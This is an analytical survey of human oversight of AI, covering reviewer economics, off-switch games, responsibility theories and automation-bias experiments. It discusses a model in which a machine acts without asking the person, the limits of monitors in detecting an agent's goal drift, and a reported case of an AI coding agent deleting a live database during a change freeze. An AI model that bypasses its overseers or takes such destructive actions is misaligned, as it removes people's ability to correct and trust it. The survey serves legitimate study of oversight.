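In a simple case, an action is worth +10 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and a reviewer judges either kind correctly with probability q. If 95% of actions are good, letting everything through is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 per action. Having the reviewer decide is worth 9.5q − 5(1 − q), which is higher than 4.5 when q is above 9.5/14.5, or about 0.66. The table gives the same calculation for other systems.

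| Share of actions that are good | Best policy without review | Value per action without review | Accuracy at which review breaks even | Value per action with a 90% accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Block everything | 0 | 0.53 | 7.10 |
| 95% | Allow everything | 4.50 | 0.66 | 8.05 |
| 99% | Allow everything | 8.90 | 0.91 | 8.81 |
| 99.9% | Allow everything | 9.89 | 0.99 | 8.98 |

For the least reliable of these systems, even a reviewer who is barely better than chance is worth having. Without a reviewer, it would be better to block everything the system does, but a 90% accurate reviewer makes it usable. When 99% of a system's actions are good, the same reviewer does slightly more harm than good. Out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer catches 9 of the 10 bad ones, which prevents 900 units of harm, but also blocks 99 good ones, which loses 990 units of benefit.

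Part of this decline comes from assuming that the reviewer makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A 90% accurate reviewer has a d′ of about 2.6. If they set their alarm line using the formula in the previous section, they would block only about 1.5% of good actions and still catch about 65% of bad ones. For the 99% system, review would then be worth 9.40 points per action, more than allowing everything. Even so, a perfect reviewer adds only 1 point per action to the 99% system, compared with 9 to the 90% system, before deducting anything for their time.

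Higher stakes can make review worthwhile again. If a bad action caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even accuracy for the 99% system would fall to about 0.50. An organisation that gives a system more dangerous work because it has become more reliable may need its reviewers as much as before. Higher volume can also offset better reliability. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

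The calculation also treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, though it probably falls as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. The incentive to check can also weaken. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people checking carefully can grow rapidly as AI becomes more accurate. For example, if a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct result, checking affects the bonus only when the system has erred, which happens in one case in 10 at 90% accuracy and one in 100 at 99%. The bonus would have to be about ten times as large at 99% to justify the same effort.

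In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people may accept an AI's advice even when they know they would be more accurate on their own, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. A reviewer who saves effort this way need not be irrational or biased.

### When the machine has private information

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and find that the best plan may have the machine sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

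In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the machine knows which system the code it has written suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth 5 on the new system but −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the machine always asks before running the code, the person cannot tell which code it has written. Their best policy is then to say yes only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The machine does better if it runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The person then knows which code they are being asked about, and the average value rises to 1.75.

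Here the machine bypasses the person for the person's own benefit, at least as the payoffs measure it. Garber and colleagues warn that payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. If the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring becomes an optimal plan again. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or giving the machine a limited way to send messages, can make the machine defer less under the best plan.

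These results assume that human feedback requires no resources and that there is only one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. In that model, the machine's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns from rather than from uncertainty about what the person wants.

### Formal and real authority

The person in the file example has the right to decide but lacks some of the information needed to decide well. Economists had already studied this problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

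Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager. They must choose one project or none, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. Each can put effort into finding out, and more effort makes success more likely. If the principal has formal authority and learns the values, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she rubber-stamps it, which is sensible because a blind choice could be disastrous and his favourite is usually worth something to her too. In that case, the agent has real authority.

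This depends on the agent's proposals being better than nothing for the principal. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if some aren't, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent provides verifiable information that rules out the harmful projects. A right of refusal can therefore be useful even to someone who can't evaluate the proposals unaided, as long as they can check the evidence they demand.

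Several things can shift real authority to the agent while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A principal with too many subordinates has less time to learn about each decision, and one who must decide urgently makes only a cursory check. This can motivate human agents, who put less effort into finding good projects when they expect a superior to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an optimal organisation always overloads its managers to some extent. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a person supervising AI agents. If software needs no encouragement to look for good options, overloading the supervisor reduces their control without making the agents search any harder.

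*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to software that supports managers' decisions. It points out that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still approve every decision.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that resembles having a human on the loop. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse the action later. Reversing it lowers her own payoff, so she does it only when the loss from the action is large enough to justify it. The agent has more freedom than under prior approval but less than under full delegation.

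### Keeping people attentive by giving them the decision

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an employer who can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI identifies the employer's best option with probability E, at no extra cost, and otherwise learns nothing. The employee can also investigate, but this takes effort, and the employee may prefer a different option from the employer. Whichever of the two lacks the final decision can make a recommendation, which the decision-maker follows if it has learned nothing itself.

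The employee investigates more when they have the final decision, because their work then always affects the result, though they can still fall back on a good AI. If the AI has the final decision, the employee may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI is reliable, because their work matters only when the AI fails to find an answer.

The effect can be large enough to justify giving the decision to the employee. Suppose the AI finds the employer's best option half the time. The employee's favourite is worth 90% as much to the employer as that option, which gives the employee only 20% of what their favourite would. In a simple version of the model, where the cost of effort rises with its square, the employee works out the options 90% of the time if they have the decision and 50% of the time if the AI has it. The employer then gets 86% of the maximum under human authority and 72.5% under AI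 authority. The whole advantage comes from the employee's extra effort, because if they worked out the options 50% of the time in both cases, AI authority would be slightly better, at 72.5% against 70%.

With a much better AI, the advantage disappears. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should decide whenever E is at least as high as the employer's share of the benefit from the employee's favourite, which is 90% in this example. An employer may also prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or biased against the employee's interests, because this keeps the employee working. Deliberately weakening a medical or safety system for that purpose would be hard to defend when paying people to check it, or testing them with planted errors, might achieve the same thing.

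This argument differs from the one about catching errors because it does not require the employee to be more accurate than the AI at the start. The employee becomes better informed because they have the authority to decide. However, this depends on the employee caring which option wins, since authority would not motivate a reviewer who is indifferent to the result.

### Checking a system from outside its own record

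The models so far concern a choice of action, but a long-running AI agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal that people gave it. A monitor might try to detect this from the agent's own record, meaning all the inputs, internal states, outputs and logs available to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that the monitor cannot always succeed if two possible runs leave identical records but the agent keeps to its goal in only one. The monitor must give the same verdict on both runs, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

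Citations are an everyday example. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can look exactly like a real one, with authors, a title, a journal and a year. Readers can't tell the difference from the document alone and have to search the literature. Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters the system.

The proof requires such pairs of runs to exist, which engineers have to establish for each deployment. It also concerns perfect certification, so a monitor that reads only the record may still be right most of the time. A program can also supply the missing information, for example by searching a library catalogue, so the proof is a good argument for checks that use outside evidence but not for having humans do the checking.

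Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The result covers only an unlimited future and a very broad class of systems, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a particular system keeps its goal for a fixed number of steps. It also gives no reason to think that people could do what algorithms can't.

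Since nobody can fully certify such systems in advance, Li and colleagues recommend checks during operation and derive a formula for how far apart these can be. They divide the work into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. Let p be the minimum probability that a unit is correct if all the units before it were. A run of L units is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If the designer wants this probability to be at least τ before each check, the longest permissible gap is:

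L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the gap is 13 units. Raising p to 0.99 extends the gap to 68, while keeping p at 0.95 and raising τ to 0.9 shortens it to 2. Engineers can estimate p from tests, but τ depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept, so choosing it is a value judgment, like choosing the stopping thresholds in the previous section. A τ of 0.5 allows up to an even chance that something has gone wrong by the time of the check.

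The quality of the checks matters as much as their spacing. For a task of 100 units with a check at least every 13 units, Li and colleagues assume that each check corrects 99% of the faulty work it receives. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error is then at most 3.8%. If the checks corrected only 90%, that limit would rise to 33%, and at 80% it would rise to 56%. The formula also assumes that checks never spoil correct work. These are upper limits, so the real risk could be lower, but frequent checks by an unreliable reviewer guarantee much less than the spacing formula alone might suggest.

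Li and colleagues conclude that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes. This follows mostly from their definitions, and their proofs don't establish it. They define the goal as whatever standard the principal has set, and the principal as the person or institution authorised to set or revise that standard. Under these definitions, a machine that replaced the goal with a better one of its own would still count as having drifted.

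### The goal as a starting point

Most of these reasons for leaving a decision to a person weaken as machines improve. In the off-switch game, the benefit of waiting disappears as the machine becomes certain of what the person wants. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a reliable enough AI should have authority over the decision. The requirement that a principal authorise the goal does not weaken, but Li and colleagues assume it from the start.

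All the models also take somebody's goal as given. In the off-switch game, U is the action's value to the person with the switch. If an action is worth 10 to that person and −20 to their neighbour, a rational person allows it, and this counts as a success under the theorem. The reviewer example sets the loss from a bad action at 100 without specifying who suffers it. Athey and colleagues judge each arrangement by the employer's payoff and let the employer choose who makes the decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the legitimacy of the principal's standard lies outside their framework and that society has to judge it.

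## Philosophical and legal arguments: who is entitled to decide and who must answer

The argument on the IBM training page depends on the premise that only someone who can answer for a decision should make it. Several philosophers have defended versions of this premise without assuming that people are more accurate than machines.

### When there is nobody to blame

Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap* attributes this difference to control. A manufacturer passes control of a device to its user by providing instructions that describe what it will do. This does not work for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour.

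Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult parts. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control over the vehicle's action to be fairly held responsible for it, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Having an expert check every decision would not be an easy solution. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, which would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check each diagnosis.

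Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime, Sparrow finds no satisfactory candidate for blame among its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself. A just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical. This requirement supplies the premise missing from IBM's argument for the case of killing in war, and it would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

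That is also the main weakness of Sparrow's argument. If a weapon killed 10 civilians where soldiers would have killed 100, refusing to use it would mean 90 more deaths so that someone could be held responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

The gap is also narrower than it first appears. Matthias points out that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error. Anyone who deploys such a system therefore knows it will make errors, though not which ones. They can answer for accepting the risk of losing the vehicle, even if they may be unable to answer for the particular hole it fell into. Matthias partly concedes this, saying a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers.

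### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments supported it without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base a definition on a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make the process someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

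The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Past success doesn't prove that it does. In one of their examples, a program correctly distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that had hit only lawful targets would fail the condition if it would also have fired with children present. Tracking requires reliability when circumstances change, and a machine might turn out to be better at that than a person.

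The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail even when everybody means well. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

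Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. A legislature can supply the reasons that a system tracks. For example, a driverless car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its owner interprets them differently.

A system can also meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of it and is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a separate moral question. A bank's loan model might track the bank's reasons perfectly without tracking the applicants'. The definition helps to determine who must answer for the model, but not whether the bank was entitled to set the model's goals.

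### Three functions that stay with people

People can perform the three functions that Ghanem reserves for them (specification, accountability and last-resort halt) without approving each action. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", the set of actions that the system may take by itself. For example, the system might be allowed to block a suspicious network address if the block expires automatically. People check a sample of these actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope either need approval or are forbidden.

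Ghanem distinguishes an operator, who approves or performs single actions, from a supervisor, who monitors the system and can halt it. He gives most of the authority to an "accountable owner", who owns the specification, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results even when nobody is in the loop. The owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. Only people may change the specification or the envelope, accept remaining risk, retrain or replace a model, disable a safeguard, or sign off an incident.

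Someone can answer for a system without having approved its actions. In 2025, for example, an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, though the data survived in a snapshot. The company that sold the agent then separated test data from live data, and its chief executive answered for the failure in public.

The argument about specifications assumes that a requirement belongs to "whoever the system is for". It is clear enough who that is when a company buys software for its own use. But a system that assesses welfare claims might be for the agency, the claimants or the taxpayers, who may want different things from it.

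The argument for a human power to halt depends on the argument for accountability. An attacker who corrupts the models or their training data may defeat every check that relies on them, so the power to halt must come from outside the models. Ghanem accepts that a simple automatic device could provide this outside check, but still involves a person because someone must be accountable for trusting the device and setting its thresholds.

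### Approval by institutions

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, and that by relying on such oversight, the policies make faulty systems look safe to adopt and shift the blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

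Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a tool that can't change any is useless. If the court didn't trust the program, it should not have let judges use it.

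In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

This objection would hold even if reviewers were perfect. If they caught every false match, police facial recognition would become harder to oppose, including for people who object to the surveillance itself. Checking matches gives a reviewer no say in whether the police should have the system.

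Green's alternative has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the plan before the agency can use the system. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This gives the public much less power than requiring a council's approval, because the agency can proceed despite objections, though a court may later review whether it took the comments seriously.

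Where decisions need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm make most or all of them, since too much human involvement could make them worse. The proposal relies heavily on the approving body, and a majority might approve a system whose errors fall mainly on a minority. Green would ban some uses outright, but somebody has to decide which ones, and Green concedes that securing robust public participation is an open challenge.

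### Deciding in advance, or paying for harm

Michael Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that high stakes make last-minute human overrides less reliable. Soldiers might have a report linking a threat to a white van, and then see a white van. They may kill civilians if they attack, or miss an attacker if they don't. Santoro thinks the armed forces should decide how to balance these risks in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because individuals under fire can't do so consistently. He also thinks operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unexpected change in its pattern of attacks.

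Some people object that combat is too unpredictable for this. Santoro replies that a stressed soldier would probably also fail in a situation too novel for a well-trained model. This reply is good when the soldier has no more information than the system, as in the case Santoro describes, but much weaker when the soldier has information that the system lacks.

Santoro would hold everyone in the chain accountable to different degrees. An engineer who ignored known failures is more responsible than one who followed the rules in good faith, just as military law distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. But if everyone acts in good faith and a weapon still destroys a school, there may be nobody to blame. Whoever set the acceptable level of risk can at least be required to explain and reconsider it.

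A bolder alternative is to let the more reliable machine decide and make a company pay for any harm. Suppose a program misses 5 cancers in every 10,000 scans and radiologists miss 20. Using the program would catch 15 more cancers, and its maker could compensate the 5 patients whose cancers it missed. Requiring a radiologist to confirm every reading might lose some of that benefit. Under existing strict liability rules, someone must pay for harm even without being at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that these rules require much less control over events than criminal responsibility usually does.

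This is a strong argument about compensation, but somebody still has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Suppose preventing one more missed cancer would cost the maker £300,000. If the damages for a missed cancer are £200,000, a maker concerned only with money will pay them and leave the program as it is. If a court or legislature sets them at £400,000, the maker will improve the program. Whoever sets the damages therefore helps decide how many cancers the program misses. Paying damages also doesn't show that the maker was entitled to impose the risk, especially on people who don't benefit from the program.

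Dividing liability is harder when several parties contributed to the harm. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest learning from British cases about workers who had inhaled asbestos under several employers and later developed cancer, where nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed this later that year for mesothelioma, the cancer in question, and under the Compensation Act 2006 each responsible employer is liable for the full damages. Courts can estimate exposure to asbestos, but they have no obvious common unit for comparing a developer's design choice with a reviewer's decision.

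### Counting the questions a machine asks

Chiodo and colleagues also classify human-in-the-loop systems mathematically. They use the "oracle machine" from computability theory, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" if the answer can change which outputs are still possible. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. They illustrate three types of system with a program that plans a driver's route:

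- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The program proposes one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- In endpoint action, there is exactly one real query, and its answer is the output. The driver chooses from several routes.
- In involved interaction, there is more than one real query, and possibly no limit on the number. The driver and the program work out the destination, timing and stops together.

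In computability terms, a system with trivial monitoring computes a total function, so the person has no effect on its output for any input. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the system consults the person, who acts as an oracle, once and then halts. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the system can consult the person repeatedly.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so a long exchange makes the result easier to explain. But it also mixes the person's contribution with the machine's, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a failure. When the person acts only at the endpoint, it is easy to identify who made the choice but hard to know how the machine arrived at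 the options.

The trade-off is plausible for long exchanges, but the mathematics doesn't establish it, because the formal definitions don't include responsibility or explanation. One of their examples also counts against it. In that example, 20 yes-or-no questions about a route could be replaced by a single choice from 2²⁰ options, or about a million. A driver could express the same preferences either way, and it is hard to see why answering 20 recorded questions would make them less responsible for the route. It is also not always fair to blame the person who is easiest to identify, because someone who makes one choice at the end may have had no way to judge the options.

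The classification measures a person's influence on a computation, which is different from authority over the system. It treats the power to halt as trivial, although Chiodo and colleagues recognise its importance for safety. It also excludes human input during development. Ghanem's accountable owner could set all of a system's limits without answering a query.

### When control is only apparent

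A human who seems to be in control but isn't can cause a different kind of harm. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the owner's insurance card is digital. The clerk looks like someone the owner could persuade, but has no power to make an exception.

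The owner wastes effort on an appeal that cannot succeed and loses a real opportunity to contest the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also describe such encounters as a risk to people's dignity. This can be true even when the refusal is correct. Citizens also can't properly debate whether to automate a decision if they think a person is still making it.

The opposite illusion, "faux automation", hides people behind an apparently automatic system. If human moderators wrongly remove a post and its author blames software, the author may demand less automation when more might have helped. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues still think some illusions may be justified, such as a care robot's human manner, which might comfort someone who is ill.

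Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often people are misled. The argument also doesn't show that a human should have control. The motor vehicle office could end the deception either by giving the clerk the power to make exceptions or by replacing the clerk with a machine and telling people that the decision is automatic.

### A reviewer, an official or a collective body

People often use these arguments to justify having someone check each decision, but most of them support authority at a higher level.

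| Argument | Individual reviewer | Senior official | Collective body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Only with real control over the case | Can answer for accepting the risk | Can share the cost through taxes or insurance |
| Meaningful human control | Possible but not required | Suitable if they understand the system and their own responsibility | Can set the reasons to track, but at least one individual must still understand the system |
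| Ghanem's three functions | Not required | Strong support | Can own the specification |
| Green's institutional approval | Only where experiments show a benefit | Must justify the system | Strong support |
| Limits set in advance | Monitors for general failure | Strong support | Can set the law and doctrine |
| Payment for harm | Not required | Not required | Courts or legislatures set the price |
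| Objection to apparent control | Only with real discretion | No preference | Needs accurate information about who decides |

A collective body has the best claim to decide which losses other people should bear, particularly if those people can vote for its members. It is less suited to answering for the result. If a council approves a system by five votes to four, the four can disown the decision, and the five may have left office by the time the system fails. A council also can't meet at short notice to stop a system that is doing damage.

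These weaknesses are a reason to divide the authority. A council could set the system's purpose and the acceptable losses, while a named official runs the system within those limits and can halt it at once. After a halt, the council would decide whether to restart it. Otherwise, an official who disagreed about acceptable losses could overturn the council's decision by halting the system indefinitely.

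### Whether they could have done otherwise

Matthias thinks people are responsible only if they could choose between suitable alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt, disagree. They think responsibility depends on whether the process behind an action would respond to different reasons, and does not require that the person could have brought about a different result.

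An example in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows that a reviewer can be answerable for a decision even when she could not have changed the outcome. A reviewer reads a loan application carefully and approves it. Unknown to her, a software fault would have turned a refusal into an approval, so the loan would have gone through whatever she did. She still approved it for her own reasons, and it is fair to ask her to justify that. If she had instead fallen asleep and the loan had gone through automatically, her employer could blame her for sleeping but not for the loan, since she could not have stopped it even if she had been awake.

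People can be answerable for a decision they made even if the result was inevitable, but it is unfair to blame them for failing to prevent something they could not have prevented. Overseers are usually accused of failing to stop something, so a reviewer who had no power to stop it has a good defence.

People who cannot avoid a harm may still be responsible for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but could have chosen not to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly think that pilots should check beforehand whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. A reviewer who agrees to check more cases than anyone could may also share the blame, but only if they could realistically have refused. Senior officials usually have more freedom to refuse.

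Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions. Such a person could have refused, so it seems fair to expect them to explain a failure or resign over it. It is much less clear that they could be guilty of a war crime they neither intended nor foresaw. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and volunteering for blame doesn't establish any of these. The proposal therefore only partly answers Sparrow, who requires that the person be justly held responsible.

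A final decision-maker must have real alternatives. A new minister may have to answer for errors made before she arrived, which is reasonable if she can change what happens next. But if her department depends so heavily on a system that she cannot stop or revise it, she is not the final decision-maker, even if the law names her as responsible.

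## Controlled experiments: what reviewers catch and what responsibility changes

Experimenters measure how often reviewers accept an AI's wrong outputs by giving people tasks with known answers and comparing what they do with and without AI.

### People and AI together against either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

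People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 as measured by Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results). If results follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 on the same measure (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

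The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

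This weakens the case for giving people the final decision because they catch errors. A human final decision reduced performance when the AI was better than people at the task, which is often why organisations adopt an AI. The benchmark is demanding, though, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its AI will do better, and taking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever had better luck in the experiment. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

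Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

### Language models

One of the best-known early experiments with a language model involved 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on tasks it could do well but could make their work worse on other tasks. GPT-4 is now old, so the tasks it failed are mainly of historical interest.

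In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar review of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in the 2024 review, but the margins of error overlap.

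The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI agent, built on a different family of models, largely agreed with the first. The review also includes only peer-reviewed experiments. These take time to publish, so most of the models it covers are probably well behind the best ones of late 2026.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment on how people's work changes as the models they use improve. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks such as revising a report or evaluating contracts, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Having any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. Models trained with more computing power did better work by themselves, but people using them did no better than people using models trained with less. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard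 and stop when they reach it. The pay may have encouraged this, since every grade of 5 or above earned the same bonus. The participants were also producing work, not checking it. They used a simple chat interface, so the results may understate what newer AI agents would add.

Employers are already moving workers from carrying out processes to overseeing what generative AI produces, according to MIT Sloan. Its account draws on a 2026 report by Armstrong and Shah of MIT, also called *Humans in the Loop*, on more than twenty companies in industries from healthcare to manufacturing. The study was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how many errors the workers catch. But one of the companies' uses of AI is helping novices perform as if they had more experience (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2026). A novice who relies on AI this way is probably worse at the task than the AI, and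 so poorly placed to check it.

### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly programmed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

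In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% right when it was programmed to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. They were nearly 12 percentage points more confident in their answers than the people without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

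Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In a Wharton Executive Education interview in *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one part of the work while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

Despite all this, the chatbot helped on average. Participants with access got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access would improve their results as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. But with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would still get only about 69% right, largely because they often didn't consult it. The same people can therefore consult an AI too rarely and still trust it too much when they do.

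The puzzles are a hard test because their wrong answers are designed to look right. The participants also had little at stake and no particular reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time. A reviewer whose job is to look for errors might do better.

### Whether professionals do better

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think they would. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid per task and gain little from careful checking. Three of the nine used experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence of automation bias was much weaker.

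In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, but this may also lead them to reject good advice. Participants relied on the AI more when they had less time. When Shaw and Nave imposed a 30-second limit on each puzzle, accuracy fell, but they found no reliable evidence that the limit made people worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

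The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An employer could therefore reduce the errors its reviewers let through by making a rejection as easy to record as an approval.

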